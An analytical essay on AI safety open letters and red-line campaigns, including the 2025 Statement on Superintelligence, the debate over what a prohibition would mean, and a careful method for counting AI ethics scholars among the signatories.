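### What changed by 2026

The signed text of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had the same eight sentences in February 2026 as at launch, but the organisers had revised the FAQ. They added children's safety and mass persuasion, and gave much more detail on cyberattacks. They also cited treaties on landmines and nuclear weapons that the largest military powers refused to join, as proof that smaller countries can act on their own. At launch the organisers had stressed that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disaster, so the treaty examples may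 reflect less hope that the great powers will cooperate.

The two new examples fit the reports from the campaign's workshops. The organisers held six workshops in five countries, including sessions in New York, Delhi and Paris, and say that "the same six risk domains" came up independently at each: CBRN uplift (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons), loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. With the additions, the FAQ has at least one example for each domain.

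Surveillance is not among the six risks listed in the call, although it has been in the FAQ since launch. Impersonation is also missing, unless it counts as manipulation.

At the London workshop, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed seven domains, including "human rights & justice". The Future Society lists four red lines under that heading. One would ban the use of AI to monitor or target people for their political beliefs or lawful expression, and another would give everyone a real way to challenge an AI-influenced decision that materially affects their life. The others concern criminal sentencing and the mass collection of personal data. Participants gave examples such as welfare eligibility, asylum claims and predictive policing. These red lines are much closer to AI ethics research than anything in the call itself.

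The claim that six domains came up everywhere can still be true, because human rights may have come up in London and not in some of the other cities. But "independently" is too strong. The Future Society helped organise both the campaign and the London session, and writes that the gathering around the launch directly informed that session's discussion. People who attend a workshop on the Global Call have also probably read its FAQ.

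The organisers' method of choosing domains may also work against a red line on surveillance. They describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". No government wants terrorists to get help with a pathogen, so governments give up little by banning such help. A ban on mass surveillance restricts governments themselves, and the London participants noted that the presence of non-democratic states limits how far red lines based on human rights can go. The more weight negotiators give to agreement among all states, the more likely they are to drop the red lines that matter most to the present-harm camp. An appeal avoids this problem because its organisers can add an example without asking any government to obey it.

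Red-line proposals still address present harms. Children's safety covers sexual images that people already make with AI, and the London participants wanted to prohibit systems from encouraging self-harm. These harms have seldom been central to the dispute between the two camps. Rights-based red lines also have support elsewhere. The Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* describes a meeting in Geneva where people debated how to apply red lines under international human rights law. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines in September 2026.

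The organisers meanwhile narrowed their own demand. On 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect published the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until it can be done safely. The preamble still mentions manipulation, children and systematic human rights violations. Its supporting demands, for legal liability and independent auditors who can publish their findings, resemble what civil society groups had asked for at Bletchley Park. But it would limit only one AI capability, and that capability mainly worries the catastrophic-risk camp. The organisers argue that self-improving AI would leave institutions too little time to deal with all other risks, including those to human rights.

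## The text of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The organisers of the Global Call left governments to choose the red lines. On 22 October 2025, a month after the Call was announced at the UN, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which proposes only one red line. Its signers ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed "safely and controllably", and also "strong public buy-in". An AFP report on SpaceDaily said the statement echoed the earlier letter at the UN.

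### Thirty words and a preamble

The 30-word demand does not explain what is wrong with superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute gives the reasons in the preamble, which first acknowledges that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, then says that many leading companies also aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. It lists concerns about "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security risks, and "even potential human extinction".

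The 2023 extinction statement mentioned only one risk from AI, extinction. The 2025 statement lists it last, after the word "even", so someone who expects superintelligence to cause mass unemployment and nothing worse can still sign. The institute kept the word "extinction", whereas CeSIA had left it out of the Global Call to avoid losing the support of heads of state.

The preamble reflects the concerns of the present-harm camp less than the order of the list suggests. AI ethics researchers write about civil liberties, but the concern here, as in the Global Call, is future systems rather than the software behind a wrongful arrest. In the preamble's terms, such software is presumably a tool, and the institute mentions only the benefits of tools. Hardin (2026) wrote in the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that leading figures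 wanted "controllable AI tools" for health, energy and education. (The institute's site now dates the release to 27 March 2026.) Hiring software and loan models are also tools, and much AI ethics research is about the harm they do.

### From a risk to a prohibition

The institute borrowed the phrases "succinct statement" and "common knowledge" from the Center for AI Safety's preamble to the extinction statement. It aimed to show how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told TIME that people already held these beliefs but did not feel free to voice them. Hendrycks had said much the same of industry leaders two years earlier.

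The demand changed more than the preamble. Signers of the extinction statement had agreed that a risk deserved priority, and the institute now asked them to support a prohibition. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi placed the text between the two letters of 2023 because it is more prescriptive than the extinction statement but doesn't ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI. He signed it, though he had declined to sign the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety made a similar comparison in its newsletter.

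How much the new demand would restrict in practice depends on when superintelligence might arrive. thezvi pointed out that the demand's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within a few years, and argued that a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect them during that time. But the organisers told TIME that superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years.

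The preamble also doesn't match the demand. A person can oppose a rush to superintelligence and still want companies to approach it slowly, which the prohibition would not allow until both conditions held. In *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host says he signed because he does "oppose a rush", especially one that relies on AI improving itself. That phrase comes from the preamble and is weaker than the prohibition he signed.

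### Why the text is so short

TIME reported that the statement "was kept minimal to attract a broad and diverse set of signatories". In the LessWrong post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark (2025), the institute's president, gave another reason for leaving the statement's terms undefined. He wrote that experts and legislators should settle the wording of laws later, once there is the political will for a ban. He compared this to laws against child pornography, whose drafters defined who counts as a child only after broad agreement that some ban was necessary.

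The institute may also have signed up its best-known supporters before most people saw the text. A commenter on *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, a LessWrong post by the user Ishual and others, recalled circulating the statement in secret and thought major signatories had already committed by then. This is one person's impression, but it fits the number of prominent people on the list at launch.

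Ishual and colleagues had a harder time getting signatures for a short statement of their own supporting a ban on superintelligence. They sent it to people who had done technical safety research, and some who agreed with it still declined to sign. Their reasons included an ambiguous term, the omission of their own main concern, and the lack of any mechanism for lifting the ban. The institute's two conditions at least address the last objection.

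### Which breadth the institute wanted

The Future of Life Institute mainly wanted signatories from across American politics and public life. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, it recruited the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to try to appeal to President Trump's movement. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. Other signatories included evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, actors, musicians, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Tegmark told Castanet that earlier disputes had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". The institute asked in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* who would have predicted Bannon and Rice on the same open letter.

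Political breadth is different from breadth across the two research camps. Bannon and Rice disagree about a great deal, but neither is known for studying how algorithms affect people who claim benefits or apply for jobs. Hardin's list of the kinds of people who signed includes Nobel laureates, national security experts, religious leaders and "cultural figures", but not AI ethics scholars or civil rights groups. Some may have signed, but the institute did not advertise them.

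Some individual signers did raise worries about present harms. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wrote that AI did not need to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising. He connected this complaint about products already on sale to the prohibition by claiming that this is what companies mean by superintelligence. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights commissioner, wrote about human rights and inequality, but as problems that AI could help with.

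Tegmark also wanted to divide the catastrophic-risk camp. His LessWrong post distinguished people who want to race to superintelligence safely from people who don't want a race at all. People from both groups, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, had signed the extinction statement. He wrote that the new text "conveniently separates" them and that making the public aware of the difference was a key goal. He offered the new statement to the heads of all the leading US AI companies, and none signed.

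The absence of company heads removed one objection critics had raised in 2023, that these executives were using a warning to advertise their products. The organisers also presented the campaign as a challenge to the companies. One signer on LessWrong worried that a line in the announcement email, "Let's take our future back from Big Tech", would put off people who work at those companies. The same line might appeal to AI ethics researchers, who have long criticised the companies' power.

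Five months later, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought the institute closer to the groups that had opposed the Bletchley Park summit. Its endorsers include the institute, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The AFL-CIO had signed the 2023 letter to Sunak.

### What counts as superintelligence

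The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's wording is "most cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes AI that is "vastly more capable than humans", and Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* uses superintelligence as another name for AGI. These differences could matter in court. A system that outperforms everyone at mathematics, law and programming but can't remember what it did last week might be superintelligent under the "most cognitive tasks" definition but not under the preamble's.

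Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the same objection in Shapira's debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He imagined an AI system that has solved the open problems in mathematics, speeds up science and AI research, and reasons about law better than any person. Ball expected such a system by roughly 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous, but he feared that a legal definition of superintelligence would ban it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper that cites the statement, also questions whether the law can easily turn "likeness to a human mind" into a computational threshold. It adds that a prohibition may drive the work underground or offshore.

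Tegmark, who had just organised a call to prohibit superintelligence, replied that the law need not define it. Under his proposal, a company with a powerful system would have to show independent experts that the system would not, for example, teach terrorists to make bioweapons or escape human control. A regulator would refuse approval until the company could show this. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Ball observed that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban.

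Tegmark's proposal could do more for the present-harm camp than the statement itself. He told Ball that the law should define "the harms that society is not okay with", and a legislature could include discrimination among them. Ball considered such expansion dangerous. He predicted that politicians would end up forbidding models to cause job losses, which a trade union might well welcome, and that established interests would use the rules to block useful technology.

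### Who certifies the consensus, and who counts as the public

Tegmark wanted the experts who judge safety to have no money at stake. This would rule out many of the people who know most about the largest models, because they work for the companies that build them. Approval by a panel would also not amount to "broad scientific consensus", since a regulator can approve a medicine while many scientists object. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that AI research lacks a good way of forming a consensus and that NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, should provide one. It also responds to the objection that the field is too fragmented for this to be worth trying.

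Ball's more basic objection was that researchers may have to build much of a superintelligent system to find out whether it is safe. Under a prohibition, only a specially authorised group could do that, which would give it a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. thezvi disputed that these were the only alternatives, and thought that people could reduce the risk from a superintelligence to an acceptable level but never prove it safe.

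The public's consent is equally hard to measure. The institute released an American poll with the statement, but a poll in one country cannot show that people elsewhere agree. A commenter on Tegmark's post who had signed the extinction statement would "happily sign" the first condition alone. This commenter had lived in California for decades and distrusted important decisions made by popular vote, citing free speech and immigration as good things that people instinctively dislike. The commenter accepted that the statement does not require a referendum, but a vote or a poll seems the most likely way to measure the public's consent.

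Public buy-in is also the part of the demand closest to what the present-harm camp asked for in 2023, when the DAIR statement and the letter to Sunak called for the people affected by AI to have a say. But those people may be a minority. If 70% of a country approved of a system that treated the other 30% badly, the institute could reasonably call that strong buy-in, even though the people with the most to lose had no effective say.

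### Is it a ban?

Stuart Russell, who signed, wrote in the launch release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. But Tegmark said in the same release that experts "want to ban it", and the institute's newsletter has "Ban" in its title. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, according to thezvi.

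Russell's description fits the first condition, since makers of medicines and aircraft must also demonstrate safety before selling their products. It doesn't fit the second, because the FDA does not consider whether the public wants a new drug to exist. Under the statement, a developer could meet every safety requirement and still be unable to proceed without public support.

Signers also seem to disagree about whether the prohibition should ever end. Yoshua Bengio wrote about what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. Miotti, the head of ControlAI, similarly defines it as swarms of AI systems "which no human can control" in a September 2026 article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. If this definition is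 right, scientists could never agree that a superintelligence was controllable, and the prohibition would be permanent.

### What a prohibition might involve

The most detailed plan for a prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote the statement's two conditions and outline a possible agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits the computing power for training AI and the research that makes training more efficient.

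The training limits depend on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. States would prohibit new runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would forbid training another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows where the danger begins and because they want to stop before AI can automate AI research. Under their plan, the prohibition would immediately affect ordinary AI development, contrary to thezvi's reading of the statement.

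To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues consider the restrictions on research necessary because better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's number each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only about 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could then train it without supervision. Inspectors would therefore interview researchers as well as count chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

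They admit that the agreement would sacrifice benefits from AI, impose costs on industry and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Monitoring scientists and their computers would itself restrict freedom, and "losses of freedom" is one of the concerns in the statement's preamble. They argue that the present course is worse because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave that power with one to ten people. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. Before lifting it, governments might require years of success in solving control problems and an established consensus on the methods, and might add conditions on unemployment and concentrated power.

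Signatories of the institute's statement did not endorse this plan, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for it yet. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests how a vague statement could help create that will. In its model, a moratorium serves a state's own interest if losing control of AI would be harmful enough. Governments act on how harmful they believe it would be, so expert warnings can make an agreement more likely, but the paper acknowledges that greater concern does not necessarily lead to new policy.

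### Refusals by people who share the worry

One commenter on Tegmark's post, apparently an OpenAI employee, agreed that AI needs thoughtful regulation but called the statement "vague, hard to operationalize". The commenter thought AI would go well only if developers were open about their work, and expected that a prohibition would lead companies or countries to develop it in secret. They also encouraged any colleagues who wanted to sign the statement to do so, and did not believe OpenAI would punish them.

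Another commenter wanted to pursue global coordination but also prepare for its failure, and thought that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. The statement does not ask any developer to stop alone, so the commenter seems to be objecting to Tegmark's division of the safety community into two sides.

Ball, who accepts that dangerous AI is possible but thinks it less likely than Tegmark does, objected most to the "until proven safe" clause. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, he said he would have kept quiet about a statement that "we shouldn't do this ever", but this clause concerned him because he could not see how research would continue. His objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement and had imagined that the drafters added the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

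Some people did not sign for reasons unrelated to the wording. Tegmark wrote that someone at a leading company had said he would sign if he did not fear for his career. Tegmark invited employees with the same fear to email him how many colleagues would have to sign before they would.

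## The signature lists: how many AI ethics scholars signed

Few of the best-known AI ethics scholars signed the four main appeals. In a panel of twenty, only Kate Crawford appears as a signer, on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Less famous researchers in the field did sign, including several who signed the pause letter early. Any count therefore depends on who qualifies as an AI ethics scholar and how much of each list is visible.

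### Deciding whom to count

It is better to define the population of AI ethics scholars before looking at any signature list, for example as everyone who had published at least three papers at FAccT by the end of 2022, three months before the pause letter. Picking the ethics scholars out of a list gives a count but not the share of the field that signed. Five signers would be a lot from a field of 50 people and very few from a field of 2,000.

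Requiring several papers excludes people who publish in the field only occasionally. David Krueger, who helped push for the extinction statement, co-authored *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, which appeared at FAccT in June 2023. If one FAccT paper from any date were enough, he would count as an AI ethics scholar who signed.

The FAccT rule also has gaps. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at Pisa who signed the Global Call, co-wrote in 2008 one of the first papers on discrimination in data mining, ten years before the conference existed. Philosophers and lawyers often publish in journals and books instead. Repeating the count with a second group, such as regular contributors to a technology ethics journal, would show whether the answer changes.

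Job titles are a poor substitute for publications when identifying AI ethics scholars. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories to the extinction statement includes an "AI Ethics Lead" for Google Photos and an "AI Ethics Maestro" at a standards body. A search for "ethics" would find both but miss Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom the center lists under "AI Scientists" (the only other category is "Other Notable Figures"). On the Global Call, the same search would miss Crawford and find Vincent Conitzer, who holds a post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI but works mainly on game theory and cooperation between AI systems.

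### Matching names

Exact name matching will miss some signatories. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh appears as "Sean O'Heigeartaigh" on the pause letter, and Catelijne Muller, the president of the Dutch group ALLAI, appears as "Cateijne" on the Global Call. The list of scholars can also cause mismatches. Margaret Mitchell used a pseudonym on "Stochastic Parrots," so a population built from FAccT's author lists might not contain her real name for that paper.

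Matching by surname alone creates the opposite error of counting scholars who didn't sign. Arvind Narayanan is a well-known fairness researcher, but the Narayanan who signed the extinction statement was Srinivas Narayanan, a vice president of engineering at OpenAI. Hanna Wallach studies fairness in machine learning, while the Wallach on the Global Call is Wendell Wallach, who used to chair a technology and ethics group at Yale. The two Wallachs are easy to confuse because both work on ethics. Someone has to compare affiliations for each match, and ask the person if the affiliation doesn't settle it.

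The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories also changed over time, and a high position on it does not mean that somebody signed early. Bill Gates and Congressman Ted Lieu are missing from a capture of the page from 31 May 2023, which survives on an unofficial mirror, but both were among the first eight names by October 2024. Des Browne, a member of the House of Lords, appears in the 2023 capture but not among the names displayed in October 2024. He may have withdrawn, or the center may have moved him further down.

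The launch list is better evidence of whom the organisers approached and persuaded beforehand, while the latest list is better for checking whether a person ever signed.

### What a small sample can show

Suppose a researcher draws 100 people at random from the FAccT population and finds that three signed an appeal. The best estimate for the whole population is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A sample of 100 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing three or fewer signers if the true rate were 8.5%, and the same chance of containing three or more if it were 0.6%. In a field of 1,000 people, the number of signers could plausibly be anything from 6 to 85.

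Even if a sample contains no signers, a small share of the whole group may still have signed. Suppose the researcher checks 60 people and none of them signed. If the true share were 5%, the chance of drawing 60 non-signers in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. That is unlikely but possible, so the true share could still be about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the largest plausible share after finding no signers is 3 divided by the sample size. Claiming that fewer than 1% signed would therefore require checking about 300 people and finding no signers.

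A low share is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because most researchers never sign any particular open letter. A natural comparison group is a sample of AI safety researchers, chosen by the same kind of rule and checked against the same copy of the list. Suppose 3 of 100 ethics researchers and 10 of 100 safety researchers signed. The interval for the safety group runs from about 4.9% to 17.6%, which overlaps with the interval for the ethics group. If the two populations were equally likely to sign, samples of this size would differ by at least that much about one time in twelve.

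These intervals account only for random sampling error. If the researcher's copy of the list stops halfway down, or the name matching misses names with accented letters, the true figure will be higher than the estimate, and the interval will not account for the difference.

### A panel of twenty

A simpler rule is enough for a check by hand. The panel below lists everyone who wrote or co-wrote any of six well-known works on AI ethics, all available before the pause letter came out.

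| Work | Subject | Authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Gender Shades* | Facial analysis software that made most errors on darker-skinned women | Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru |
| *Actionable Auditing* | Whether companies improved such software after researchers named them | Deborah Raji, Joy Buolamwini |
| *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* | Why a technically fair algorithm can still be unfair in use | Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Janet Vertesi |
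| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Standard documentation for training data | Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern, Briana Vecchione, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Hanna Wallach, Hal Daumé III, Kate Crawford |
| *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* | Costs and risks of ever larger language models | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell |
| *Fairness and Machine Learning* | Textbook | Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt, Arvind Narayanan |

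The panel is made up of famous people rather than a random sample, so the intervals above do not apply to it. The works were also chosen by judgement after the lists were public, which a proper count should avoid. This choice affects the result, because without *Datasheets for Datasets*, Crawford would drop out and the panel would have no known signers.

Three sets of names are available to check. For the pause letter, a blog post, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), reproduces roughly the first 500 entries, less than 2% of the 31,810 signatures that the Future of Life Institute now reports. For the extinction statement, the center's page of October 2024 shows several hundred names above a "Show More" button. The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives names on its front page and in a much longer list, *Individual Signatories*, so a name's absence there is stronger evidence that the person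 did not sign than it is for the other two.

In the table, "publicly refused" means that the person published an objection to that particular text. These entries come only from the DAIR reply to the pause letter, so they leave out scholars' refusals in articles and interviews. "Not found" means only that the name is not in the set just described.

| Panel members | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Global Call | Statement on Superintelligence |
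| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crawford | Not found | Not found | Signed | Open |
| Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major, Mitchell | Publicly refused | Not found | Not found | Open |
| Barocas, boyd, Buolamwini, Daumé, Friedler, Hardt, Morgenstern, Narayanan, Raji, Selbst, Vaughan, Vecchione, Venkatasubramanian, Vertesi, Wallach | Not found | Not found | Not found | Open |

The last column is open because its entries must be checked against the full list that Hardin mentions in the launch release. The total number of signatures is not a substitute for that check.

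At least eight of the twenty signed, wrote or organised some other collective text on AI between 2023 and 2025, so a general dislike of open letters doesn't explain these results. For example, Gebru, Buolamwini and Raji signed the FAccT statement, and Narayanan helped organise the safe harbour letter.

### The same check for AI safety

A comparison panel can follow a similar rule. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has six authors, and the pause letter's first reference note lists nine more for its eight works on advanced AI, which makes a panel of fifteen people.

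| Appeal | AI ethics panel | AI safety panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, early names | 0 of 20 | 2 of 15 |
| Extinction statement | 0 of 20 | 10 of 15 |
| Global Call | 1 of 20 | 3 of 15 |

Many more people on the safety panel than on the ethics panel signed the extinction statement. The safety signers are Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, John Schulman, Jacob Steinhardt, Joseph Carlsmith, Brian Christian, Dan Hendrycks, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Hendrycks organised the statement, but excluding him would hardly change the difference. The unread names behind the button could add a few people to either panel's count, but they would have to favour the ethics panel heavily to close the gap.

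The difference is small on the Global Call, mostly because the number of signers from the safety panel fell. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has six authors, five of whom had signed the extinction statement, but none of the six appears on the Global Call. The three signers from the safety panel are Russell, who founded one of the organising centres, and Tegmark and Hendrycks, who lead groups whose staff the organisers consulted. One signer in twenty is a poor result for an appeal to AI ethics scholars, but the Global Call also did badly among prominent safety researchers who had no connection with the campaign.

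The rule for choosing the safety panel is not neutral, because it relies on the Future of Life Institute's reference note, and the institute naturally cited people whose views it shared. Drawing the panel from conference papers would avoid this problem.

### Scholars outside the panel

Several AI ethics researchers were among the early signatories of the pause letter. *List of Signatories in the Letter* includes Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. It also includes Jeroen van den Hoven, who founded the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who has studied bias on the web, and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.

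Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon has the closest ties to the panel. Vaughan, Daumé and Wallach were three of his co-authors on a 2019 study of what industry teams need to build fairer systems. If his entry is genuine, a researcher central to the fairness field signed the letter that the "Stochastic Parrots" authors rejected. However, all six entries come from an unofficial copy and date from a period when false names were getting onto the list.

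Fewer AI ethics scholars signed the extinction statement. Kasirzadeh signed it, as did Nick Couldry, a sociologist who writes about companies' extraction of personal data, and Marina Jirotka, who works on responsible innovation at Oxford. Gebru and Mitchell did not sign, but Marian Croak, a Google vice president, did. Croak is an engineer and executive rather than an AI ethics scholar, but Google had put her in charge of its responsible AI research in February 2021, after Gebru's departure.

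A scholar who refused to sign one letter might still sign the next, as Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, did. She criticised the pause letter in March 2023, when PC Gamer also quoted her complaint that serious but non-existential risks don't get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention". By 31 May she had signed the extinction statement. The two positions are compatible because she had objected to the letter's focus on human-level AI, and the extinction statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction.

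The Global Call drew the widest range of people from the present-harm camp, though not all of them are scholars. The front page of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* displays these four:

- Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California and a researcher at Microsoft, studies the labour, data and natural resources behind AI.
- Rachel Adams heads the Global Center on AI Governance and writes about AI and global inequality.
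- Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also signed the pause letter.
- Beeban Kidron sits in the House of Lords and founded 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online.

Crawford and Adams meet the definition of an AI ethics scholar used for this count. Rotenberg and Kidron are better described as campaigners who have long worked on present harms.

The longer list adds Pedreschi, his colleague Fosca Giannotti, and Winfield, who signed two of the four appeals. Global Call for AI Red Lines also lists Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab in India, Gry Hasselbalch of the European group DataEthics, and Fabian Lütz, who researches algorithmic discrimination in Lausanne. The head of AI at the Spanish trade union UGT signed too. Most of these people work outside the United States, while nearly everyone on the panel of twenty works there. Counting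 only famous American researchers would therefore miss much of the Global Call's support.

By a generous hand count, at least six AI ethics scholars were among the early signatories of the pause letter, three or four were on the extinction statement, and eight or more were on the Global Call. These are minimum figures from reading down the lists, so they can't be converted into shares of the field, but they are enough to rule out the claim that no AI ethics scholars signed.

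### Organisations on the Global Call

Organisations are easier to count because there are only about a hundred. Connected by Data signed the Global Call, two years after coordinating the letter to Rishi Sunak. The Center for Digital Democracy, an American privacy and consumer protection group, also signed, as did ALLAI, whose president the Future of Life Institute had quoted in its April 2023 brief. Digital rights groups from outside Europe and North America are well represented, including Paradigm Initiative, which works across Africa, and LAPIN in Brazil.

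The front page of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not list the best-known institutions of the present-harm camp: DAIR, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Data & Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute. It also does not list the Trades Union Congress or the Open Rights Group, which were Connected by Data's partners on the Sunak letter. Crawford co-founded AI Now and signed the call, but the institute is not listed, which shows that a person's signature does not necessarily imply an institution's support.

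Some organisations have rules against joining outside campaigns, and others may not have been invited. But Amnesty International is also missing from the list, and the organisers of a call that mentions human rights violations had good reason to want it there.

### False names and the checks that followed

The false entries for Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping on the pause letter were easy to catch because LeCun could deny signing and Xi was an implausible signer. A false entry for a moderately well-known fairness researcher could have stayed up much longer. If none or only one of the scholars in a panel actually signed, a single false entry would change the result.

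Before publishing any name, the Future of Life Institute now verifies the email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its data vetting team review the entry. It labels people "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with them or they have publicly said they signed. It also gives an address people can write to if their name appears by mistake.

The other organisers have similar procedures. The Center for AI Safety sends each signer a verification email, and the Global Call's team reviews each submission before publishing it.

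An email check proves that someone controls an inbox, but not that they are the professor whose name they typed, unless the address belongs to the professor's university. Direct contact and public declarations are much stronger evidence. When counting ethics scholars, it would be sensible to look for a public declaration for any surprising name and mark the entry as unconfirmed until one is found.

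Duplicates are a smaller problem but easy to overlook. At least thirteen people appear twice among the first 505 entries in *List of Signatories in the Letter*. Four consecutive names recur in the same order eleven places further down, which suggests that the blogger copied the list while the page was changing, rather than that all four signed twice.

### Why the top of a list is a bad sample

Organisers put famous names first. DW noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were at the top of the extinction statement's list of signatories, and the Global Call's list opens with a Nobel laureate and a former president. This is good publicity, but it means the most visible names on a list have little in common with the rest.

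A January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's page shows only 50 names. Kasirzadeh, an AI ethics scholar, is the 43rd. Dori-Hacohen, Couldry and Jirotka are also signatories but are not among the 50, so a reader relying on this copy would wrongly conclude that they did not sign.

The names at the top of a list can also make it look more diverse than it is. Crawford is twentieth of some 65 people on the Global Call's front page, ahead of the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Rotenberg was 22nd on the pause letter. Organisers who want support from both camps have a reason to display the few ethics signers they have. If they do, ethics scholars will make up a larger share of the first 50 names than of the whole list.

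### Totals that disagree

Several signatory totals have been reported for the Statement on Superintelligence, and some of them conflict. On its launch day, 22 October 2025, The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories, while The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000. The difference may only reflect what time each outlet checked, or whether it counted everyone or just the prominent figures.

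The later numbers are harder to reconcile. The statement's own website showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, while the Future of Life Institute's main site showed 134,015 in both June and August. A change over time is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

The lower figure may come from an animated counter. Many websites make a number climb from zero when the page loads, and an automated copy can capture it before it reaches the total. The figure might also be an old total the page had stored, since it is not far above the 65,000 the institute had announced in its newsletter. The higher figure is safer to quote, with its date, because it appears in two copies.

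The Future of Life Institute says that the total of 71,390 signatures includes 5,000 from the same petition on Ekō, a campaigning platform. A forum user called plex, who posted a link to the institute's statement on launch day, thought that the Ekō version involved less checking and gave signers more privacy. If that is right, some signers are in the total but not on any public list, and matching names could not identify any AI ethics scholars among them.

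The Global Call's headline figure, by contrast, is "300+ prominent figures", which leaves out many of the people on its longer list. The organisers invite only people of some standing, but the longer list also includes several students, a parish priest and at least one high school pupil.

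## Interviews with people who signed

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the pause letter's earliest signatories why they had signed. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they reported that almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of.

### How the students ran the study

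The students emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public. They also wrote to nearly every early signatory at MIT, reasoning that an email from an MIT address would at least reach the inbox. They asked everyone for a 30-minute interview about the letter, how far the person agreed with it, and where AI was heading. Anyone too busy could fill in one of two online forms instead. The students sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 people.

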